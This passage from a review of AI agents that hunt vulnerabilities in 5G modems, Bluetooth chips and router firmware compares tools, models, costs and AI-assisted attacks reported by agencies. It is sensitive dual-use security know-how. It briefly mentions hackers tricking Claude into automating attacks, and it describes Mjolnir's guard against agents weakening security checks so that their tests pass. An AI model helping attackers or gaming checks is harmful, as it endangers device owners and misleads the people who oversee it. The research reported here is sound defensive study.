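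ConSeT found seven flaws, which is not an unusually large number. Ranking the tools by number of flaws would be unfair, since each team tested different phones, and later tools ran on modems in which makers had already fixed earlier findings. ConSeT's main contribution is finding flaws that other tools are poorly suited to find. 5Ghoul, for example, changes messages without using the rules that relate their fields, so it would produce a particular contradiction between fields only by chance.

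### An agent in charge of the tests

Hua and colleagues gave the language model much more freedom. Their system, 5UGUE, is an agent that searches the web and a collection of research papers, studies recorded 5G messages, writes a test, sends it to a real phone by radio, reads the phone's log and decides what to try next. It keeps a written plan because a long run exceeds the model's context window. After five unproductive tests in a row, the agent framework prompts it to rethink its strategy.

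The agent runs without human intervention, typically for one to two hours, but people had built the radio equipment and connected the phones beforehand. Physical hardware was less of an obstacle than in the Bluetooth and controller cases because software could both deliver the tests and recognise a crash.

The team tested five phones, four with MediaTek modems and one with a UNISOC modem, and repeated each experiment five times. Runs averaged 21 crashes per phone, about 4.5 of them distinct. The experiments produced 46 distinct crashes in total. The chipmakers confirmed 44 of these, but other researchers had already reported them. The other two were new, high-severity flaws in MediaTek modems.

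The paper calls many crashes "novel" because no public source mentioned them, but the makers already knew about most of them, as with WPSplinter. Old firmware is probably part of the reason. The phone that crashed most often, a OnePlus Nord CE 2, had a security update from May 2023, and the UNISOC phone had one from December 2020.

Hua and colleagues ran 5Ghoul on the same phones in 150-minute runs. It averaged 1.2 crashes per run and found none on two of the phones. On the OnePlus Nord CE 2, 5UGUE caused its first crash after 4.5 minutes on average, compared with 88 minutes for 5Ghoul. Two of 5Ghoul's creators worked on the new study, so the team presumably knew how to run it well.

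But the agent could look up known flaws in this OnePlus phone's modem, because 5Ghoul's earlier findings and programs that exploit them are public. When the researchers gave 5UGUE a better tool for reading code on GitHub, a software-sharing website, average crashes per run rose from 7.2 to 12.8, entirely because of flaws that were already public. A later version could queue up to five tests in a single step and remember more of its work. These changes raised the average to 32.2, including more crashes that were not public.

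The researchers blocked the agent's access to the research papers, GitHub and the 5Ghoul website to see how much it depended on published work. Only one run in five then caused a crash. They studied that run, added its search strategy to the agent's instructions and had the agent keep a structured record of what it had tried. After these changes, the agent averaged 17.4 crashes on the same phone, 2.8 of them distinct, although two of the five runs found nothing. 5Ghoul had averaged 1.4 crashes on that phone, 0.6 of them distinct.

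The agent was therefore still ahead without the published exploits, but only after people gave it a good method. On the UNISOC phone, it caused 22.2 crashes per run under these restrictions and 11.6 with full access, so search strategy seems to matter at least as much as access to earlier research. The block also couldn't remove what the language model may have learned about 5Ghoul during training.

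The cost of a run on the OnePlus phone ranged from $2.15 to $36.40, depending on the model. Spending more did not reliably produce more crashes. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, averaged 35.8 crashes for $4.39, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 32.2 for $21.98. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 5.8. Claude found slightly more distinct crashes than Kimi, 10.0 against 8.6. The gap between Kimi and Claude is too small to rank them, because Claude's five runs varied from 16 crashes to 52.

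5UGUE can alter messages in lower layers that lack the formal definitions ConSeT relies on, but its results are harder to interpret. A log may show where the modem failed, but Hua and colleagues could not determine the underlying mistake without the source code. ConSeT at least links each crash to a broken rule. Hua and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary and suggest adding ConSeT to their agent.

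The researchers also adapted 5UGUE to Bluetooth by changing its instructions and the tool that sends messages. On an ESP32 chip, it found an average of 1.6 distinct crashes per run, but the researchers could not reproduce three of the eight distinct crashes. The agent was fairly easy to adapt to another protocol, but the Bluetooth result is less convincing than the 5G one.

### Flaws that do not cause a crash

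A device that skips a security check may keep working normally, so a crash detector can miss the mistake. *BSFuzzer* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for such mistakes in Bluetooth Low Energy, the version of Bluetooth found in phones, wearables and many household devices. The model, xAI's Grok-3, extracted rules from a specification of more than 3,000 pages and proposed tests that break them. It then compared each device's reply with the one the specification requires.

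On nine chip modules and ten phones, the system found 36 problems, of which 34 were new. Many had the same cause, and merging these left 19 distinct mistakes. Nine of the problems received CVE identifiers. Most of the mistakes could only interrupt service, but three weakened security in ways that a tool looking only for crashes would have missed. One let a device resume a connection with an old encryption key, another let encrypted communication start after pairing had failed, and the third made a device fall back to an older and weaker pairing method.

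A language model can misjudge the replies. Yang and colleagues checked 3,000 of Grok-3's verdicts by hand. It was right in 85.8% of cases when the test changed one field, but only 74% when the test sent messages in the wrong order. It wrongly reported a problem 467 times and missed a real one 77 times. People therefore had to examine the reported problems before treating them as flaws. ConSeT avoided most of this work by using the model before the test and relying on crashes to identify flaws.

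The team also compared BSFuzzer with four other tools on four chips, giving each tool 24 hours. BSFuzzer found 15 flaws, and no other tool found more than five. Its advantage came entirely from flaws in logic and message order, since SweynTooth, a Bluetooth fuzzer that uses no language model, found just as many memory flaws (four). LLMIF, which uses a language model but was designed for a different protocol, found three flaws, as did the general-purpose fuzzer Boofuzz, so adding a language model was not enough by itself. BSFuzzer could also follow the stages of a Bluetooth connection and check whether each reply made sense at that stage.

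Conventional methods still find Bluetooth bugs when testers have the source code. *FuzzBT* (2026) describes a fuzzer that tracks the state of several Bluetooth protocols at once and derives its starting inputs from the code. The fuzzer found 18 previously unknown bugs in the Bluetooth software of Linux and of Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. The bugs received nine CVE identifiers.

The same is true of Wi-Fi. Black Duck's commercial fuzzer, Defensics, found both the ASUS router flaw described earlier and a flaw in TP-Link's Archer BE400. A single malformed frame could trigger either one. *Saecred* describes a fuzzer for SAE, the password handshake in newer Wi-Fi networks. The fuzzer uses a grammar to describe how messages are structured and a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of rules, to fill them in. In tests on six commercial access points and the open-source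 program hostapd, it found several cases in which software misread handshake messages.

Saecred can thus handle relationships between fields without a language model, which is practical for one handshake with a limited set of messages. The 5G rules that GPT-4o extracted were spread over several long documents, so using a language model there is likely to save much more expert labour.

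## Comparative tests of agents that analyse firmware

An agent that reads router firmware usually produces a written claim that a flaw exists, which a person or another program then has to check. Such a claim is less definite than a modem crash, which a test program can record automatically. Researchers have compared these agents with each other, with conventional tools and with human analysts, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

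### Agents that create other agents

A router's firmware can contain thousands of files, and one flaw may involve several of them. An analyst might have to trace a web request through a script into a compiled program, then through a series of functions. An agent working alone tends to lose track of where the data came from. Developers often add a coordinating agent that assigns tasks to others, but on a large firmware image the coordinator loses track too.

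*LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FirmHive, a system in which every agent can create further agents during the analysis. The first agent starts at the top of the firmware's folders, picks out the folders and files that matter for the task, and creates a new agent for each. An agent examining a compiled program can then create others that follow a piece of data from function to function. Each new agent starts with an empty context and a narrow task, and returns its result to the agent that created it.

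Agents that examine files also record their findings in a shared store. If one agent finds a memory error in a library and another finds that the library handles outside input, the store lets them connect the two findings. Zhang and colleagues limited each agent to 30 steps and capped the depth of the tree to prevent endless growth. Even with these limits, the median search for vulnerabilities used 248 agents on one firmware image.

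Researchers compared FirmHive with four baselines on 49 firmware images from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda. The five tasks ranged from finding stored passwords to finding complete vulnerabilities. The baselines were a single agent, the same agent with a store for its notes, a fixed sequence of agents, and a team of agents under a coordinator. All used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1. FirmHive took about 16 times as many reasoning steps as the baselines, inspected 2.3 times as many files and raised 5.6 times as many alerts.

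These multiples match an average over all four baselines and all five tasks. The two single-agent baselines typically stopped after fewer than 50 steps. Compared with the coordinated team alone, FirmHive took about 10 times as many steps and raised 4.6 times as many alerts. The fixed sequence of agents raised far fewer alerts than FirmHive, even though it opened more files.

FirmHive also used many more tokens in its search for vulnerabilities, at 17.4 million per image, compared with 2.1 million for the coordinated team and 0.2 million for the single agent. The comparison is good evidence that FirmHive can make use of a large number of tokens, but it doesn't show how well a simpler system would do if it were run repeatedly until it had used as many.

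### Alerts, crashes and vulnerabilities

The 1,802 vulnerabilities reported in the abstract of the FirmHive paper are the system's own alerts. Each alert flags data from an untrusted source that appears to reach a dangerous operation without adequate checks. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 200 of them by hand and judged 142 (71%) to be real and 42 to be false. The paper does not account for the other 16. If the sample is representative, about 1,280 of the 1,802 alerts are real.

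The team also reviewed 100 alerts that FirmHive had rejected and found that 26 were real. The paper doesn't give the total number of rejected alerts, so readers can't estimate how many real flaws the system rejected.

Zhang and colleagues report that Mango, a conventional static-analysis tool, raised 1,109 alerts with a precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) of 47.9%, which would make about 530 of them real. FirmHive's larger total comes mostly from kinds of flaw that Mango doesn't look for. On the two kinds that both tools cover, FirmHive raised 1,206 alerts, only slightly more than Mango.

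Zhang and colleagues also counted a flaw as real even if an attacker had to join the network and log in with a valid password to exploit it. An attacker using WPSplinter needs to do neither. Manufacturers also reuse code across models, so some of the 1,280 flaws are probably the same mistake in several products.

The gap between alerts and vulnerabilities can be much wider. Forescout ran RAPTOR, an open-source agent framework for security research, on OpenNDS, which provides the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. RAPTOR raised 72 alerts and discarded 66 of them itself. The researchers then had a second agent test the other six on a running copy of OpenNDS, and only two proved real.

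In November 2026 Forescout published a larger study of ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch them* that the automated stages produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, of which 66 were new.

| Test | First count | After merging or automated filtering | Confirmed | Previously unknown |
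|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIZM ZERO on one TOTOLINK router | 236 | 35 | 27 | At most 16 |
| FirmHive on 49 firmware images | Not given | 1,802 | 142 of 200 checked | Not given |
| RAPTOR on OpenNDS | 72 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Forescout's system on ten network stacks | 362 | 312 | 99 | 66 |

A headline could use a number from any of these columns. There is no standard rate for converting one into another, because the share of alerts that survive filtering and review depends on the code, the filter and what the reviewers count as a vulnerability.

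Crashes are stronger evidence than alerts because something observable happened, but they are easy to overcount. One bug can crash a device hundreds of times, and the maker may already know about it. Chipmakers already knew about all but two of the distinct crashes that 5UGUE caused in phone modems. Counting crashes also misses flaws that don't cause them, such as the Bluetooth security weaknesses that BSFuzzer found.

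### Testing against a project's own requirements

Some flaws are hard to recognise from the code alone. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source projects for roots of trust, the chips or parts of chips that check a computer's firmware before it starts: Caliptra, for datacentre chips; OpenTitan, used in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT. None of these is a radio device. The tests covered firmware and one of OpenTitan's circuit designs, which engineers also write as code. A mistake in a circuit design is especially serious because nobody can patch it once the chip is made.

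Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the necessary privileges. The flaw caused no crash, and an agent could recognise it only if it knew which senders the chip was supposed to trust. Secure code can also look redundant. OpenTitan checks some values twice in a row so that the chip is still protected if a voltage disturbance makes it skip one check. An agent that doesn't know this might report the second check as a mistake, or fail to notice where it is missing.

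The Mjolnir system therefore gives its agents a short document, at most 90 lines, on what the chip must protect and from whom. One agent surveys the project and summarises its design, including deliberate oddities such as the double checks. Other agents then each examine one source file. Another agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer agent rejects claims that the source code and the requirements do not support.

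For each surviving claim, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw and runs it with the project's own test programs. For example, Caliptra's tests can run on a software model of the chip, and tests of OpenTitan's circuit design run in a simulator. An agent could cheat by weakening a security check and then showing that it fails. To prevent this, ordinary software does not count a test as proof if the agent changed anything outside the test files. The reviewer agent also rejects tests that replace the code in question with a stand-in. If a test fails for lack of real hardware, the claim stays open but unverified.

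The team ran Mjolnir three times on Caliptra's main firmware with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It reported 24 findings, and Caliptra's maintainers, who did not know which system had produced them, labelled all 24 as real after the team settled some disagreements, giving a precision of 100%. Four versions of a single agent using the same model had a precision of between 67% and 79%. Mjolnir's precision fell to 76% without the requirements document and to 80% without the agent that surveys the project.

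A Mjolnir run cost about $180, while the single agents cost less than $5. One of the single agents examined each file separately and reported 33 findings per run. Nine of the 12 that the maintainers sampled were real, which suggests about 25 real findings per run, compared with Mjolnir's eight, although this agent did not merge duplicates. A maker with staff to sort through the reports might reasonably prefer the cheaper agent. Mjolnir's main benefit is that maintainers waste less time on false reports and receive a working test with most of the real ones.

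On the 56 findings that more than one maintainer judged, the maintainers agreed about whether the bug was real only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw by itself, and another more readily counted missing protections. The team resolved the 26 disputes by checking the source code, and judged 20 of the findings to be real. The results change little without the disputed findings. Mjolnir scores 18 out of 18, and the best single agent scores 82%. But Mjolnir's perfect score depends on a definition of "bug" that includes weaknesses an attacker could use only in combination with something else.

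MacDonald and colleagues also report that maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown bugs. The number of distinct bugs is probably lower, because 37 of the 64 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and the total includes any duplicates across scans. Even a finding with a working test can be false. In one case, the simulated test reached a part of the system that the real hardware would have blocked.

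### The model and the framework

A better result can come from the agent framework or the model inside it. Forescout compared eight models in April 2026, using simple prompts to imitate an inexperienced attacker. All eight completed two research tasks, which required finding a known flaw in a small program. Four wrote a working exploit for a simple program, and two managed a harder one.

In 2025, Forescout found that 55% of 50 models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to write exploits. The improvement since then is real but hard to measure, because the 2025 group included poor models sold on criminal forums, while the 2026 group were mostly successors to the best performers. A person also had to carry out the models' exploit instructions in 2025, whereas the 2026 agents ran the tools themselves.

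Forescout then gave the same eight models a more realistic task, using an older version of OpenNDS in which its analysts had already found serious flaws by hand. The researchers removed several of the easier flaws and asked each model five times to find a critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

| Model | Simple exploit | Harder exploit | Successful OpenNDS runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
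| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No | 1 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | No | 0 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | Not attempted | 1 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | No | Not attempted | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | Not attempted | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Refused | Refused | 0 of 5 |

Five of the 40 runs succeeded. In 28, the model reported a flaw that did not exist or that an attacker could not exploit, and in seven it missed the flaws. Kimi passed both exploit tests but reported false flaws in all five OpenNDS runs. DeepSeek failed the simple exploit test but found a real flaw once. Short puzzles are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on a real project, and one run is not enough to judge what it can do.

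The Mjolnir study separates the effect of the framework from that of the model more clearly. MacDonald and colleagues looked for 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Mjolnir framework found 10 and the best single agent found seven. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, they found 17 and 12. The framework helped in both cases, but the best single agent with the stronger model found more bugs than the full framework with the weaker one. In the tests on Caliptra's main firmware, the stronger model also cost less, $31 per run instead of $180, because it read far less text.

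Each system attempted the 34 bugs only once with each model, so chance may explain part of these differences. When the team repeated the scan of Caliptra's main firmware five times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one scan.

Gemini 4 Argon also dismissed fewer of the real bugs it found, which explains part of its advantage over the weaker model. The weaker model's agents initially found 18 of the 34 known bugs, but its reviewers then dismissed eight. Gemini 4 Argon's agents found 19, and its reviewers dismissed two.

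In its developers' tests, FirmHive's precision varied less between models, ranging from 68.5% to 73% on ten firmware images with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Those models were all from an earlier generation and may simply have been close in ability.

### Ninety hours and nine months

In its network-stack study, Forescout used AI to find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, and the company estimated that finding them without AI would have taken nine months (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

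The system first ran code scanners with 32 rules for suspicious patterns. Agents using Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers stepped in where necessary. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80.

The nine-month figure comes from Forescout's own Project Memoria, in which its researchers and their partners found almost 100 vulnerabilities in 14 network stacks. Pogorelec says the project lasted 18 months, including about nine months of manual code analysis in 2020 and 2021. Project Memoria had already included seven of the ten stacks in the new study.

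This was not a controlled comparison. One person working full-time for nine months would put in about 1,500 hours, some 17 times the 90 hours the AI-assisted study took, but the published accounts do not give the size of the original team. The 90 hours also exclude the time spent building the system, writing its rules and refining the agents' instructions. The researchers used records of earlier investigations to help write those rules, so the new system benefited from years of manual work. The estimate is reasonable for somebody who already has such a system and wants to examine another network stack, but a newcomer would have to build one first.

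Sugue (2026), in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*, reports that the automated code analysis cost $935, or $2.58 for each of the 362 initial findings, most of which were not confirmed. Including the tests that ran the software, the total cost was between $1,200 and $2,300, or roughly $12 to $23 per confirmed vulnerability. This is still cheap, although it excludes the researchers' salaries.

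Forescout sells products that identify and protect connected devices, and its chief executive promoted them alongside the results, so the company has a commercial reason to emphasise how quickly attackers could find flaws. Its report is called *Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*, but Anthropic has accepted Forescout into its programme for approved security researchers (CVP). If the study relied on that access, an ordinary customer might have had more requests refused.

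Claroty, another company that sells security for industrial equipment, made a smaller comparison with its own earlier work. Its staff had spent several hours finding five vulnerabilities in the firmware of a Zenitel video intercom. They then gave the same firmware to Claude Opus 4.6. The agent unpacked it within a minute, found the program that runs the web service and installed a tool it needed to unpack that program. It reported numerous vulnerabilities less than ten minutes after it started.

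The staff had connected Claude to a decompiler, written detailed instructions on how to analyse compiled code and supplied a template for the report. They also told it to start with the web service, which they knew to be the most exposed part of the device. Claroty said that most of the agent's findings were already known, but did not state how many of the original five it found or how many of its other claims were false. Ten minutes is impressively fast for a prepared agent to read firmware and suggest plausible flaws, but it doesn't include any testing on an intercom, so it doesn't cover everything the staff did by hand.

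### Could the models have known the answers?

MacDonald and colleagues took the most care to avoid bugs that the models might have read about in training. They used only bugs that Caliptra's developers fixed after the published training cutoffs of both Gemini models, and gave the agents no access to the web or to the project's later history. Cutoff dates are approximate, but Mjolnir and the single agents used the same models, so any knowledge of the bugs from training would have been available to both.

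The firmware used to test FirmHive comes from a collection that researchers have used since 2020, and some of the images date from 2015 and 2017. DeepSeek's training data could therefore include published flaws in these products. This would not easily explain FirmHive's lead over other agents using the same model, but it might have helped FirmHive against Mango, which is not a language model.

The OpenNDS test results show signs of recall. Four of the five successful runs rediscovered a flaw that had been public since 2023. The models placed it in a different area of memory from the one Forescout's analysts had identified. Forescout suggested that the models might have taken this location from the public description, which gives it for newer versions. The fifth success is better evidence of ability, because Claude Opus 4.6 found an unreported flaw that Forescout's analysts had missed.

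The small programs and hacking puzzles in Forescout's first four tasks are public too, and Forescout had used the same ones the year before. The models may well have been trained on solutions to them.

The flaws from Project Memoria were also public, and Forescout drew on earlier research when writing its scanning rules, yet its system rediscovered only 40% of the known flaws in the selected stacks. A system can therefore find many new vulnerabilities without searching thoroughly. Unlike the known flaws, the 66 new ones had no published descriptions for a model to reproduce.

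Claroty had never published the technical details of the Zenitel flaws, so an agent is less likely to have recalled them. In a later retest, the company had an agent try to reproduce three flaws in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. Zaltzman (2026) gives the time taken in its title, *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*. But Claroty had already published some details of those flaws earlier in the year, so the Danfoss test is weaker evidence that an agent can find unknown flaws.

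### From embedded code to radio code

None of these studies tested radio code, and some of their methods would transfer to it better than others. FirmHive works through folders and files, which suits the Linux firmware of a typical router. But the firmware of a radio chip is often one large block with no files, so agents could follow data between functions only after someone had mapped the code.

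Network stacks resemble radio code more closely. Both interpret messages from outside, often on small devices, and both can contain the same mistakes, such as copying more data than the available memory can hold. Forescout's system succeeded on network stacks, so it is plausible that a similar one would find flaws in code like Broadcom's Wi-Fi Protected Setup.

Outsiders usually have only the compiled code of radio firmware, however, and Sugue reports that analysing compiled code cost about six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long. If the same ratio applied to the whole study, the code analysis would have cost about $5,600, which many researchers and attackers could still afford. Confirming a flaw that depends on radio signals would then require equipment that Forescout's tests did not need.

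Mjolnir's method is harder for an outsider to copy because it depends on source code and the project's own tests. Its use of written requirements would suit radio protocols well, since the standards contain many rules that a compiled program does not reveal, as ConSeT's tests of 5G modems showed. A chipmaker could combine those rules with its source code and simulators to check a suspected flaw before the chip goes into phones.

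## Observed attacks and who can now attempt them

Researchers who used AI to find flaws in routers and modems reported most of the flaws to the makers, but criminals and state hackers can use the same models. British and American agencies reported in late 2026 that attackers were using AI agents against organisations in many countries. The attacks they described came mainly through websites, cloud services and stolen passwords, and the agencies named no case in which attackers had used AI to break into a router, phone modem or Bluetooth device.

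### A rise in attacks since September 2026

AI-assisted hacking began before this rise. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) reports that Chinese hackers tricked Anthropic's Claude into helping automate operations against major US companies and critical infrastructure.

In September 2026 it was still unclear whether AI had increased the number of attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The same month, CyberScoop quoted an FBI official who saw "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by states and criminals. Both can be true, because attackers can switch to AI without attacking more often.

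By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, three of its officials write in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers were using agent frameworks built to test an organisation's own defences. They combined these with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, adds that the agents tried all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems.

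The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses. The agents' tools also gave attackers only capabilities they would typically have had already, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without them. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

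The phrase "a marked rise" doesn't quantify the increase, part of which may reflect how easily defenders can detect these agents from the heavy traffic they generate. An attacker who used AI more quietly might not appear in the NCSC's reports at all, and the agency warned that future frameworks could be stealthier.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes the framework that has attracted the most attention. An ARTEX user states a goal in ordinary language, and agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no built-in model and works with many. Cheap Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined. The FBI found that people with minimal technical expertise could attack several targets at once, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three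 hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The developer of ARTEX withdrew it from GitHub in October, but copies and a commercial version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these may belong to legitimate testers, and many more panels are probably hidden behind firewalls, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

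On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to AI-run attacks in general, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and an executive order requires the term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI said these attacks had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. It named no victims or culprits, although the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI also published 102 internet addresses linked to the activity, but warned that cloud providers may since have given them to other customers (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The agencies' accounts are good evidence that attackers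 use AI agents, but outsiders cannot check most of the individual cases.

Johnson reports that the security company CrowdStrike followed an attacker who asked an agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a website's database. This kind of flaw is common and well understood, but the attacker had not told the agent which systems to examine or how.

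Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security companies are turning away clients because they cannot handle the increase in attacks, which they attribute to AI. Other companies disagree.

CrowdStrike found that many attackers were using older models, so the best models may be capable of more than the attacks observed so far suggest. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models presumably had to find a weakness the testers had not prepared.

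### Why there are no confirmed radio cases in these reports

The FBI reported that ARTEX users enter organisations by exploiting flaws in web applications, logging in with weak or leaked passwords, and abusing the trust between different companies' cloud accounts. None of these methods uses a radio. The victims include telecommunications companies, but the attacks target the companies' own computers rather than their customers' modems.

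A router's web pages are the part of a wireless device most exposed to such attacks. They often contain the same kinds of flaw as other web applications, as illustrated by PRIZM ZERO's findings on the TOTOLINK router. If an owner has opened these pages to the internet, an agent that tries everything it can reach will probably try them. Agents may therefore have already broken into routers, but through the web pages rather than the radio code. The FBI advised organisations to restrict access to the management pages of their network devices.

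Routers also suit attackers who rely on old flaws. The NCSC forecast in 2025 that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Many home routers lack those fixes. Even the TOTOLINK T10's latest firmware contained flaws that were already public, so an attacker would not need to find new ones.

In at least one case, attackers have exploited a flaw that AI helped to find. The security company Horizon3 used AI to search types of software that attackers often target, and found the flaw in SimpleHelp, a program for managing computers remotely. SimpleHelp's maker released a fix in May 2026. By about the end of June, attackers were using the flaw to install password-stealing software, according to Risky Bulletin's *Researcher drops giant cache of zero-day exploits* (2026). SimpleHelp is not a wireless product,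 but attackers could also exploit a router flaw that a researcher has reported and the maker has fixed, if owners are slow to install the update.

We know that AI helped to find the SimpleHelp flaw only because Horizon3 revealed how it had searched for it. An attacker would have no reason to do so. The FBI recognises agents by their speed, how quickly they alter a failed request and sometimes labels in their traffic. These signs appear only when an agent carries out the attack itself. If someone uses an agent at home to find a router flaw and then writes an ordinary program to exploit it, the attack will show none of them.

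Attacks over radio also leave fewer records than attacks on a company's website. A web server normally logs each request, and the company may pay someone to watch the logs. A home router may record little about messages from devices that have not joined its network. If an attack crashes the router, the owner will probably assume an ordinary fault and restart it, which can erase what it did record. A phone may keep a record of a modem crash. Researchers used such records to see the results of their tests, but hardly any owner would look for them.

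The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. Internet providers and security companies would probably notice a large AI-run campaign against home routers, because they can see the traffic that infected routers generate, but they might not be able to tell that AI was involved. A single attack on an office from a parked car could easily go unnoticed.

### Attacks on wireless devices without AI

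Attackers have taken over routers in large numbers for years. In 2016 the Mirai malware infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers, mostly by trying about sixty default usernames and passwords over the internet. Its operators used the infected devices as a botnet, a group of hijacked machines controlled together, to flood websites with traffic. Risky Bulletin describes a newer botnet, RustDuck, that was infecting routers and other connected devices in mid-2026 but was still small.

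Intruders also use network equipment to spy on the traffic passing through it. The same bulletin also describes an attacker who collected credentials from more than 86,000 devices made by Fortinet, a maker of firewalls and other security equipment. The attacker first broke into firewalls and then recorded more passwords from the traffic passing through them. Risky Bulletin does not link this case or RustDuck to AI.

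Criminals use portable fake base stations, often called SMS blasters, to send fraudulent text messages directly to nearby phones. The device pushes phones onto the old 2G standard, in which a phone does not check that the network is genuine. The messages bypass the phone company, so its spam filters can't block them. In 2025 a London court jailed a man who had driven around the city with an SMS blaster in his car. The method relies on a weakness in the 2G standard, so criminals don't need a flaw in the phone's modem, or AI to find one.

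In 2024 the security company Volexity described an early 2022 attack on an organisation in Washington, DC, and attributed it to a Russian state group. The hackers had guessed employees' passwords, but these were enough only for the organisation's Wi-Fi, because its internet services also required a second proof of identity. The hackers were abroad and out of range of the Wi-Fi, so they used the internet to break into the network of an organisation in a nearby building. There they found a computer connected by cable that also had a Wi-Fi adapter, and used it to join the target's network.

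The hackers got onto the Wi-Fi with valid passwords, so this attack did not need a flaw in radio code either. Default passwords, an obsolete phone standard and Wi-Fi without a second login check have given attackers easier routes than the flaws Kaiser or the 5G researchers found. An attacker who can use one of these routes has little reason to spend a week using an agent to look for flaws in a router's radio code. This may change as owners and phone companies close the easier routes, or if agents make radio flaws much easier to find.

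### How radio range limits an attack

A fast server can probe every ordinary internet address in under an hour. Botnets can therefore grow quickly, and a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet threatens all its victims at once. An attacker who relies on radio has to get close to each victim.

Kaiser estimates that the WPSplinter flaw affects 1.56 million gateways in Belgium, about 30% of the 5.1 million subscriptions in his figures. If an attacker on a city street could reach 50 home routers, about 15 would have the flaw on average, though the number would depend on which providers are popular locally. To reach the other affected gateways, the attacker would have to travel from street to street across the country.

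AI can shorten the search for a flaw, but an attacker still has to put a radio near the target, and being nearby also exposes them to arrest. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of Wi-Fi equipment beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.

Range limits attacks on phones less because people carry them past the attacker. Someone with a fake base station in a busy railway station could reach thousands of phones in a day. A modem flaw that works before authentication could therefore affect more people from one place than a home router flaw with the same range.

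An attacker who controls a device near the target does not need to travel there. In the Washington case, the hackers broke into the neighbour's computer over the internet and used its radio from abroad. Agents already do this kind of break-in quickly and cheaply. An attacker could have them try every organisation around a target until they found one with weak defences and a suitable Wi-Fi adapter. This is a plausible use of current agents, but the agencies' reports do not describe a case of it.

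A compromised router could serve the same purpose because it already has a radio and stays switched on. In *WiFi networks and malware epidemiology* (2009), Hu, Myers and colleagues simulated malware spreading directly between Wi-Fi routers in several US urban areas. In most scenarios, it infected tens of thousands of routers within two weeks, most of them in the first day or two. The malware had to guess passwords or break an old form of encryption that far fewer networks use now. A flaw that attackers could exploit without the password would remove this obstacle, but the malware would also have to make each router's radio send the right messages, which may not be possible on every model. The simulation therefore doesn't predict how malware would spread among today's routers, but it is a reason to take such flaws seriously in dense cities.

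### Unknown flaws from cheaper models

The security specialist Niels Provos tested whether attackers need the most advanced AI models to find new flaws, which is harder than exploiting known ones. He used two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. He described the test in an article on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region.

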